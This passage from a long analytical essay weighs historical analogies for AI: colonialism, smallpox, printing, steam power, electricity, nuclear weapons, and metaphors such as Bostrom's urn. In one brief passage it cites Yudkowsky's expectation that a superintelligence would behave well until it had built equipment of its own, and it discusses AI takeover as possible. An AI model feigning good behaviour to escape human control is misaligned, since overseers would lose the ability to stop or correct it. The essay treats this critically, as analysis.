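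The historian Quinn Slobodian raises further objections in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. People under colonial rule could hardly miss it, but many users learn what companies do with their data only when told. Empires also governed through local partners and traded with the people they ruled, so describing them only in terms of plunderers and victims is too simple. And users get something in return, including pleasure and, for over half of Americans, a share in the companies' profits through investments and pensions. Slobodian grants that the word "empire" can rouse people to act, but thinks it explains little.

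His point about pensions applies mainly to rich countries, as he says, so it is a poor answer to the journalist Karen Hao. In an interview with Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*, Hao describes Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan who worked for a contractor on a filter for OpenAI's models. His team had to read and classify descriptions of sexual abuse, with a quota of 15,000 items a month. Such work paid about $2 an hour. Okinyi's mental health collapsed and his wife left him. OpenAI told Hao that the work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity.

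Okinyi had taken a job, however bad, whereas the mita forced men to go to Potosí. His position was closer to that of the hired miners of Zacatecas. People with few alternatives have little power to bargain, with or without an empire, and this is the cause the cases share. Remedies could therefore include minimum standards that still apply when the work moves to another country.

Hao's other main example is a data centre that Google planned to build near Santiago, Chile, and cool with local drinking water during a drought. She said it would use over a thousand times as much water as the residents did. The blogger Andy Masley showed in late 2025 that this figure was far too high, apparently because someone had confused litres with cubic metres, and Hao acknowledged the error. Her account of how hard it was for residents to get Google's attention doesn't depend on the figure. In 2024 a Chilean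 court partly reversed the project's permit, and Google said it would redesign the centre to use air cooling.

Although Hao speaks of empires in general, her closest model is the British East India Company, which began as a trading business and ended up ruling much of India. It ruled for about a hundred years, from its victory in Bengal in 1757 until the crown took over in 1858, not the couple of hundred she says. It won that power with its own army, which no AI company has, although Hao thinks the companies and the US government are each using the other to expand.

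Some of these writers also make a causal claim that isn't an analogy. The Berkman Klein Center's *Data colonialism and political economy big tech* (2025) quotes a review of Couldry and Mejias's later book by the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun. She credits them with showing that colonialism's legacy makes the harms of technology fall unevenly. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac make a similar argument in *Decolonial AI* (2020). One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where the law gave voters less protection. If colonial rule left some countries with weaker laws and poorer workers, it is one cause of what companies can do there now. Supporting that claim requires tracing the effects of colonial rule over time, as Dell tried to do for the mita, rather than showing that Google resembles the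 Spanish crown.

### Disease as a model of shared failure

The analogy can rest on imported disease, which can do harm without anyone intending it. People could infer that AI failures do more damage when they strike everyone at once than when they are spread over time.

If smallpox reaches a village of 100 people who have never had it, and 90 fall ill in the same fortnight, each healthy person has nine patients to feed. In a town of 100 where 70 people have already had smallpox, perhaps 27 of the other 30 fall ill, which leaves 73 healthy people, or nearly three to look after each patient. The virus is the same in both places, but some patients in the village die of thirst or hunger because too few people are well enough to care for them. Nahuatl accounts of the 1520 epidemic describe such deaths, so the link between shared exposure and extra deaths is well supported in the historical case.

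Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI to read scans and plan their staffing. If they use many different systems and one fails, the other hospitals can take the urgent patients. If 90 use the same system and it fails, the remaining ten can't take them all. Dependence on the same software has already caused widespread disruption. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. No AI was involved, but a few popular AI models could create the same kind of dependence.

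CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, and most of the machines were working again within days. Even smallpox, which nobody could withdraw, did not empty the Americas in a single epidemic. The analogy therefore gives good support to a forecast of sudden, widespread disruption but very little to a forecast of lasting collapse. Lasting collapse would be more plausible if people could not remove the faulty system, for example because developers had published the model for anyone to copy or because hospital staff had forgotten how to work without it.

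Antibiotic resistance may be a better analogy for some of these harms. Doctors and farmers bred resistant bacteria themselves, through millions of separate uses of antibiotics, most of which seemed reasonable at the time.

### The four parts compared

Several of the comparisons above involve competition, though none treats it as a separate use of the analogy. Hao observes that each European empire justified itself by claiming to be better than its rivals, and that each AI company now does the same. The table gives the best version of the inference from each part of the episode.

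| Part | Lesson drawn for AI | Shared cause | Main difference | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Early reports are a poor guide to the size of the change | The people who know most gain from exaggeration | The land's size was fixed, while people affect what AI becomes | Good as a warning against certainty, but no help in estimating the size |
| Competition | Rivals press on when each would prefer to slow down | Whatever one gives up, another may take | Governments can bind the companies within their borders, but no authority could bind all the crowns | Fairly strong until a law or treaty covers the main rivals |
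| Disease | Harm is worse when it reaches everyone at once | Those who would help are in trouble too | Engineers can often withdraw or repair a system | Good for sudden disruption, weak for lasting collapse |
| Conquest and rule | A small force can take over with divided opponents, and the strong can exploit the weak | Local allies, and people with few alternatives | AI's aims are in dispute, and companies have no armies | Enough to show that takeover is possible, but not how likely it is; stronger for exploitation |

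### Differences that affect every version

Europeans took decades to learn how large the Americas were, and fifty years passed between Columbus's first voyage and the New Laws. Douthat expects AI's effects to arrive much faster, which would leave lawmakers less time to correct mistakes. In a follow-up, *The left need sharper AI politics*, he wrote that new AI releases had shaken the stock market almost as soon as his first column appeared. But the contrast depends on whether people today are compared to the Europeans or the Aztecs, since Tenochtitlan fell less than two and a half years after Cortés landed.

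People today have also had more warning. Moctezuma's officials met a Spanish expedition on the coast in 1518, but he couldn't have learned from them what had happened on Hispaniola. By contrast, Lobo cites a 2023 public letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and a statement the same year that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The laboratories kept training larger models despite these warnings, just as the colonists of Hispaniola kept their mines open after Montesinos's sermon.

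The most hopeful difference is that people can redesign AI, and this applies to the comparisons with both conquest and disease. Moctezuma could not alter a Spanish ship, but engineers can change how an AI system behaves, though imperfectly, and governments can require them to. This difference matters less for the comparison with empires, because people also designed the encomienda and the mita.

Finally, AI does not come from an outside society. The Spaniards had a homeland across the ocean that could send more men and that the Aztecs could not reach. AI systems run on electricity and computers that people supply, which should make them easier to stop. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to understand this and to behave well until it has built equipment of its own. If he is right, people would lose this advantage by the time they needed it. We also have no earlier civilisation's experience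 with AI to learn from, whereas the Incas might have learned from what happened in Mexico.

### The moral objection

The New York Review of Books remarks that an occupation that caused so many deaths is hardly something to celebrate. Some people object to using the conquest even as an illustration, particularly in an argument about software.

Indigenous scholars have made related objections to other comparisons. Eve Tuck, who is Unangax̂, and K. Wayne Yang argued in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that decolonisation means the return of Indigenous land and life. Their colleagues in education had begun to speak of decolonising schools and methods, and they thought this loose use let settlers feel better without giving anything up. Couldry and Mejias deny that "data colonialism" is a metaphor, but by Tuck and Yang's standard a law on data would not count as decolonisation.

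Writing in 2018 about stories of climate catastrophe, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte pointed out that many of the disasters other people dread, such as ecosystem collapse and forced relocation, have already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonialism. His criticism also applies to casting all humanity as Aztecs, which turns conquest into something that might one day happen to everyone and hides the people who still live with its results. Slobodian quotes the writer Shoshana Zuboff as saying of internet users that "we are the native peoples now", and he finds the related phrase "digital natives" unsavoury. Douthat's version has a different fault, which is that nobody in it corresponds to the people who already lived on the newly found land, although he does admit that some decisions after Columbus were morally disastrous.

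Before her book, Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* that accusing the AI industry of repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas. Instead, she compared how colonialism and the AI industry enrich the powerful at the expense of the poor.

The best reply is that a comparison can be justified if it depends on what happened and describes it accurately. Hao's argument about cheap labour meets the first condition, because colonial labour systems provide evidence of how such arrangements work. Yudkowsky's argument about unknown weapons does not, since the example of a portal to 2025 makes the same point without invoking people who died.

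Some Indigenous people make the colonial comparison themselves. Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian technologist at the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, has called data the last frontier of colonisation. The broadcaster collected about 300 hours of spoken Māori from volunteers, used the recordings to build its own speech recognition, and has refused to give them to large technology companies. Couldry and Mejias's book *Data Grab* uses the broadcaster's work as an example of resistance, according to a review that Chicago Reference quotes.

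## Other episodes: printing, steam, electricity and nuclear weapons

An invention looks like a better analogy for AI than a continent, because people design inventions and can alter them. Writers often compare AI to printing, steam power, electricity and nuclear weapons. In *Making sense of the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to resemble a mix of the printing press, the steam engine and the atomic bomb. Rehman recommends combining such analogies instead of choosing one. But this also lets writers pick whichever analogy suits their argument, so it matters which lessons each episode can support.

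### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. By 1500 printers were at work in more than 200 European towns and had printed over ten million books. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing changed how knowledge accumulates. Scribes added mistakes each time they copied a table of star positions, but a printer could correct mistakes in the next edition, and astronomers in different countries could discuss the same page. Eisenstein also thought the press was essential to the Reformation. Martin Luther's writings sold perhaps 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, far more than scribes could have supplied.

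Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that people had to make print reliable. Early printers corrected errors partway through a run and bound uncorrected sheets with corrected ones, so surviving copies of Shakespeare's First Folio differ from one another. In 1631 the king's printers published a Bible that omitted "not" from the commandment against adultery. Readers came to trust printed books as guilds, licensing laws and printers' reputations developed. This history complicates Qadri and colleagues' view that the end of copying errors was a structural consequence of the press, because the press made copies more alike but their accuracy still depended on the printer.

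The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) that European cities with a printing press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one, although they had not grown faster before. Printers may have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument. Printing began as a trade secret, and the people who knew it spread out from Mainz, so nearer cities tended to get presses earlier. His estimate is sound only if being near Mainz did not help a city in some other way. It also compares cities, so some of the growth may have come from people leaving places that had no press. Estimates of output per person in Europe show no comparable jump.

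Printing helped to break up an official canon in Germany, but it spread one in China. Chinese printers carved whole pages into wooden blocks, and the oldest surviving book with a printed date is from 868. Bi Sheng invented movable type in the 1040s, but it offered less of an advantage in a script with thousands of characters, and most printers kept using blocks. The government printed the Confucian classics in the tenth century, and cheaper texts helped more men study for the civil service examinations.

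Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Ottoman Constantinople by about 1493, but no Muslim opened a press there until the 1720s, when Ibrahim Müteferrika got the sultan's permission to print non-religious books. Many histories report that in 1485 and 1515 sultans banned Muslims from printing, but *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), by the historian Kathryn Schwartz, found little evidence for this. Low demand and the influence of scribes and religious scholars are other possible explanations for the delay.

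Rehman's lesson for AI is that a technology that spreads knowledge also spreads falsehood and propaganda, as the press did before Europe's wars of religion. The press and AI both make text cheap to produce, but the Chinese case suggests that cheap text doesn't lead to religious war by itself. As Rehman notes, a press could only reproduce what people had written, whereas AI can generate new text. The comparison may therefore understate how much propaganda AI makes possible.

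### Steam power and wages

The lessons people draw from steam are mostly about how long workers waited to benefit. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the British economy gained from steam only after 1830, more than fifty years after Watt's first engines went into service. At first, the industries that used steam were too small to affect the whole economy.

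Kishtainy also retells Friedrich Engels's account of the hand-loom weavers. In this account, spinning machines made yarn cheap from the 1760s, which increased the demand for weavers and raised their pay. Power looms then took over weaving, and the weavers' pay collapsed. But pay began to fall soon after 1805, when Britain had very few power looms, and there were still only about 2,400 in 1813. High wages had drawn too many people into a trade that was easy to learn, and power looms later ended the trade.

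Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that British workers in general had a similar experience. Output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose 12%, according to figures quoted in *Is the US economy having an Engels pause* (2019). Allen concluded that profits had grown at the expense of labour and land, and that wages began to keep pace with output only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that since the 1970s output in Britain and the United States has again grown while average wages have stayed flat.

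Whether profits took the gain depends on prices. The real wage, meaning what a wage can buy, satisfies

w/p = s·y·(q/p)

Here w is the money wage, p is the price of the goods workers buy, s is labour's share of national income, y is output per worker, and q is the price of what the country produces. With Allen's figures, s·(q/p) fell to 1.12/1.46, or 77% of its earlier level. If the two prices moved together, labour's share fell by 23%, for example from 60% of national income to 46%. If labour's share stayed the same, the goods workers bought became 30% more expensive relative to what the country produced.

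Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, found that labour's share of income had changed little, which makes prices the main explanation for the slow growth. Machines made cloth cheaper, but workers spent most of their wages on food. Population growth, poor harvests and Britain's tariffs on imported grain (the Corn Laws) kept food expensive. Parliament repealed the tariffs in 1846, so part of the delay in real wage growth came from the law rather than the machines. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth may even have been a good outcome, given how fast the population was growing.

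Wages are also hard to measure. *Unreal wages?* uses the pay of English workers hired by the year and finds that estimates based on daily rates understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. It attributes early economic growth to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more days. If a family earned more because it worked more days, its higher income isn't evidence that machines had made its labour more valuable.

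*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), an essay from ITIF, a think tank that promotes technology, uses findings like Crafts's against people who warn that AI will enrich its owners first. The essay also attacks the phrase "Engels' pause" as the work of a discredited communist, although Allen coined it. ITIF is right that historians dispute the pause. Its own explanation is that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year until 1830, so there was little for anyone to gain. This offers little reassurance about who would gain if AI raised productivity quickly.

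The Luddites are a poor example of fear of new machines. In 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began to smash stocking frames, hand-powered machines that people had used for more than 200 years. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods with untrained, badly paid workers. In Yorkshire, cloth finishers did attack machines that replaced them, soon after Parliament had repealed an old law against one of these machines. The government sent some 12,000 troops, made frame-breaking a capital crime and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Employers won partly because Parliament and the army backed them. Workers today who object to how an employer uses AI, but not to AI itself, resemble the Nottinghamshire knitters more than they resemble the usual image of a Luddite.

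In the long run, people found new work. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines "displacement" and the creation of new tasks for people "reinstatement". In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work at the AI company micro1, cite an estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. They argue that job losses show up before new jobs do, and use the spread of computers as evidence. From 1982 to 1998, new American firms added about 2.8 million jobs a year while existing firms lost about a million.

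Part of this pattern is true by definition, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, with or without computers. Comparing industries is more informative. By 1982, employment at older firms had fallen further behind in industries more exposed to automation. New firms in those industries seem to have made up much of the difference by 1998, but that estimate is smaller than its standard error.

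### Electricity and the redesign of factories

In the 1890s, a typical factory had one large steam engine that drove the machines through ceiling shafts and belts. *On the Dynamo and Email*, summarising a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, says that factory owners often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The better design gave each machine its own small motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that this removed the need for heavy shafts, so architects could design light, single-storey buildings and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required.

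Electricity took about forty years to spread through American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1900 and did not reach half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew rapidly. Waiting was often sensible, since owners of sound old factories had little reason to pull them down. The economic historian Paul David could link only about half of the 1920s acceleration in productivity growth to the spread of motors. He was responding to the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and he suggested that computers would also take a long time to raise productivity.

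Other delays had political causes, as in London's electricity supply. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that electricity reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities. In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had power, because private companies expected to lose money on rural lines. The federal government then began lending to farmers' cooperatives, and within about twenty years nearly every farm had power.

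### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply the lesson of electricity to AI and expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. For example, an AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

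Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism because people can affect the outcome at every stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that most of these limits are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor.

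AI has spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that American adults adopted it faster than the personal computer or the internet. According to the Anthropic report, 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives usage rates ranging from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, and from over 50% in Singapore to under 10% in many poorer countries.

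Comparisons with electricity exaggerate how much faster AI has spread. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite American college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and suggests that they adopted it so quickly because it was free and ran on devices they already owned. Electricity needed power stations and wires first. A fairer comparison is with appliances sold to homes that already had power. The share of American homes with an electric refrigerator rose from roughly 8% to 44% in the 1930s, despite the Depression.

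Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a technology is different from using it well. Narayanan cites figures from 2024 showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In their guide, they add that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. But use rose sharply once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which shows that a software update can remove a barrier to using AI faster than factory owners could put up new buildings suited to electricity.

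AI's capabilities have grown much faster than its measured effect on jobs. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for a model that METR tested in March 2026. Yet Esposito and Zhang found that, through the first quarter of 2026, industries more exposed to language models had neither gained nor lost more jobs than others. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but Esposito and Zhang admit that the result would look the same if AI had no effect at all. In their economic model, a gain in AI's efficiency cuts working hours by 4.6% if it comes all at once, but by only a quarter of 1% if it spreads over seven years.

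A slow start is weak evidence about later stages. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor make an unjustified leap from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The main reason to expect a break, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that advanced AI might adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. In the formula for the strength of an analogy, this is a reason to lower r, the probability that the old mechanism still operates, but not to near zero, because laws, safety tests and managers' caution would still slow deployment.

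One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions already looks doubtful. They wrote that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests, so the prediction may still hold on a strict reading.

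Another reply, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, accepts that AI is a normal technology but argues that this is no comfort. It argues that farming worsened people's health for about ten thousand years, and that industry filled British towns with pollution and disease for much of a century. Its explanation is that technologies that change production or coordination tend to help the powerful first, while vaccines and sanitation helped almost everyone at once.

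The essay's evidence is uneven. Its author got the wider list of cases from ChatGPT, then asked a follow-up question, which the author admits was leading, to get the argument that each one did harm at first. The essay also says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, but official returns for 1839 list about 420,000 workers in textile mills, which were most of the factories. That was around 2% of the population. The general point still holds, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it, since they expect AI to increase inequality much as earlier technologies did.

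### Nuclear weapons

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

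Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even if AI is not much like a bomb. It supplies concepts such as deterrence. One group of writers has adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state races to build superintelligence because rivals could sabotage its computers. Nuclear history also provides warnings about policies that failed, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones seriously.

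She lists many differences between the two technologies. AI is software with many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Inspectors would have trouble monitoring it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced broad agreement about its dangers. For these reasons, most works that discuss an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI also stress the idea's limits.

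Warnings require more similarity than Hatz acknowledges, since a failed policy is a warning only if the cause of its failure is present again. Her sample is also biased towards the analogy, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Writers who thought the comparison useless were therefore less likely to be included.

The Baruch Plan is the failure that these works discuss most fully. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

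According to Hatz, a 2021 study by Zaidi and Dafoe treats the years just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. They attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on Soviet suspicion that the plan would preserve America's lead, and conclude that no rival will consider a similar AI proposal fair. The *Global Times* has already voiced the same suspicion about Amodei's plan, in which democracies agree on limits before they approach authoritarian states.

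Soviet spies infiltrated the atomic bomb project despite its tight security. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2022 study of the project's secrecy, concluded that an AI project with equally good security would still have rivals close behind, so it shouldn't put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up, even with the spies' help, but Amodei estimates that the leading American AI companies are only months apart, which makes Ord's advice more urgent.

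Secrecy may sometimes have worked, though. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was too impure and relied on scarce heavy water instead, which may have slowed them. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts for lessons about AI, judged their success limited or ambiguous at best.

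### What had to be controlled

Nuclear controls depend on a physical bottleneck. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large plants, and inspectors can weigh the material.

The English crown found printing harder to control. From 1557 it gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near monopoly of the trade and the power to search workshops. Smugglers still brought in forbidden books from abroad, and Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. With industrial machinery, Britain most needed to control skill. It banned the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843, but Samuel Slater memorized the workings of a cotton mill and sailed for America in 1789. Electricity suppliers were much easier to regulate, because they needed permission to lay cables and could not move their networks elsewhere.

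AI has components of several of these kinds. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and Hatz describes several proposals to control chips as governments control fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, who favour this approach, note that chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect. They add that nuclear technology has no real equivalent of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Weights are more like a forbidden book, because anyone can copy them after a release. Controlling chips could slow the training of new models, but it could not recall a model that people had already copied.

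### From one case to many

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear history is a single case, and Ord warns that nobody can see how it would have gone otherwise. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, tried to count many cases instead of relying on one. For *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), its researchers looked for technologies that had jumped far ahead of their previous trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that had clearly caused a jump of more than a hundred years, including the atomic bomb, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. They also found 53 events with smaller or less certain jumps.

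Whether the atomic bomb was a sudden jump in progress depends on the measure. The gain in energy released per kilogram of explosive was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

The researchers often picked trends because someone suspected a jump, and caution that the share of trends with a large jump, 32%, is at best an upper limit for technology in general. The counts are also hard to turn into a forecast. On average a trend had 0.001 large jumps a year, which implies a chance of about 1% in a decade. But 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large jumps. If a measure of AI performance sets 20 new records in a decade, the chance that at least one is a large jump is 1 − 0.986²⁰, or about 25%. The two estimates differ because many of the trends cover centuries in which little happened. A forecaster can't tell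 from these counts whether the chance of a jump depends on the time that passes or on the number of improvements, and has to choose between the two.

The study counts only sudden technical progress, and social effects are harder to count. The table below sorts the social effects of printing, steam, electricity and nuclear weapons into structural and contingent ones.

| Episode | What followed from the technology | What varied with institutions |
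|---|---|---|
| Printing | Cheaper copies, more alike than a scribe's | Whether print divided a religion or spread an official canon, and who could own a press |
| Steam power | Work gathered around a shared engine, and cheaper cloth | The price of food and so the value of wages, and how the state treated displaced workers |
| Electricity | Separate motors for each machine, with large gains only after owners redesigned their factories | The price of power in London and Chicago, and when farms got connections |
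| Nuclear weapons | Enormous destruction from a small device, and dependence on scarce material | Whether rivals agreed to limits, and how many countries built bombs |

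## Metaphors that are not historical episodes

People also describe new technologies with metaphors that don't refer to past events, such as a river, a tool or a child. Historians can check what steam power did to wages, but these metaphors have no comparable record of outcomes. They therefore provide no evidence about p, the term in the formula for an analogy's strength that represents the chance of the outcome when the mechanism operates. They can still influence which questions people focus on and which rules a court applies.

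### Collections of AI metaphors

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), the researcher Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI. He sorts them into five groups:

| What the analogy is about | Example | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Opacity and the loss of human control |
| How it works | A parrot that repeats patterns | Bias and the lack of real understanding |
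| How people relate to it | An animal | Protection from abuse, and liability for harm |
| What people use it for | A weapon | The laws of war and the spread of arms |
| Its side effects | A pollutant | The declining reliability of online information |

Maas calls the list non-exhaustive and doesn't explain how he searched for analogies or chose among them. The list therefore shows the range of images in use but not how common each one is. Some entries, such as "software" and "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", are descriptions or predictions rather than metaphors.

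He argues that metaphors affect policy at five stages: what inventors try to build, how scholars study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame those problems, and how legislators and courts respond. His example for the first stage is Soviet computing. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than as thinking machines, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But political pressure suppressed the research as well as the metaphor, so the case doesn't show that losing the metaphor alone held the field back.

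His examples from later stages are more convincing. Comparing data to oil implies that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while comparing it to labour implies that the people who generated it have a claim to it. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders of the programs compare them to an inspector who measures every picture, because measuring a picture doesn't infringe copyright.

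Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, is more explicit about method. He complains that scholars often make up new categories for each text they analyse, which makes their findings hard to compare. He grouped 685 metaphors from a linguistic database by theme and checked the themes against 82 earlier studies, which left him with 49 categories. But the database covers metaphors for all subjects, so his categories may miss metaphors specific to AI.

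Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025) surveys dozens of newer studies. Several place metaphors on a scale from machine to deity, and the metaphors near the deity end tend to express more anxiety about control. One study collected more than 12,000 metaphors from a representative sample of Americans over 12 months, during which the metaphors became warmer and more human but implied less competence. *Metaphors for AI* found no academic analysis of the metaphors used in AI safety, such as "guardrails". It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who asked whether guardrails are much help on a dangerous path or whether we should move to a different one.

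### The stream and the ship's captain

Barnett and colleagues liken humanity to a stream that always reaches the valley floor, rather than to a ship's captain who picks a destination and steers around storms. The metaphor adds nothing to their historical evidence, but it illustrates how a barrier can fail when water finds a way around it. It fits their example of strong encryption, which the United States classified as a munition in the 1990s. The restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

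A critic who accepts much of technological determinism replies that plenty of water never reaches the ocean. Some lakes and glaciers are miles above sea level, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The critic compares this ice to the Amish, who still refuse many modern technologies. The Amish are a weak example because the United States protects them from neighbours who might take their land. The critic argues more convincingly that the route matters even if the destination is fixed. Britain was probably bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

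People can also change where water ends up. In 1900 engineers reversed the Chicago River to keep the city's sewage out of Lake Michigan, and its water, still running downhill, now flows to the Gulf of Mexico instead of the Atlantic coast of Canada. Similarly, a law could change a society's economic incentives so that following them leads somewhere different.

The captain is also a poor image because a ship has one captain, while thousands of governments and companies decide what to build. The stream, too, treats humanity as a single thing. Neither image includes competition between societies, which the essay's best argument depends on.

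### The technology tree

Barnett and colleagues also write that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged". The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player has to research some inventions before others become available. In the essay's examples, people had to be able to grind lenses before they could make telescopes, and to generate electricity before they could have electric lighting.

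The tree is a good image of prerequisites, but prerequisites leave a lot of freedom over the order in which things arrive. Suppose that nine inventions form three separate chains of three, and people must complete each chain in sequence. The number of possible orders for all nine is

9!/(3! · 3! · 3!) = 1,680

Players of strategy games with a technology tree win or lose partly by choosing which branch to research first, so the metaphor fits the view that people have partial control over technological development better than the view that its path is fixed. Differential technological development also depends on having a choice of order, since trying to develop a protective technology first would be pointless if only one order were possible.

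The technology tree metaphor is misleading about what inventors know. A game's designer draws the whole tree in advance, and the player can usually read what each invention will do before unlocking it, but inventors can see at most a step or two ahead. They can also reach the same result by different routes, as clockmakers did when they drove clocks with water, weights, springs and electricity.

### Bostrom's urn

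In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and he attributes this to luck rather than care.

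Bostrom illustrates the danger with nuclear weapons. Real ones need scarce material, but he imagines a world in which anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. In that world, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade other physicists to keep quiet, but he could hardly have explained why without spreading the secret. A government could not have removed all the glass and metal from its cities either.

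The hypothesis is more exact than the image. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

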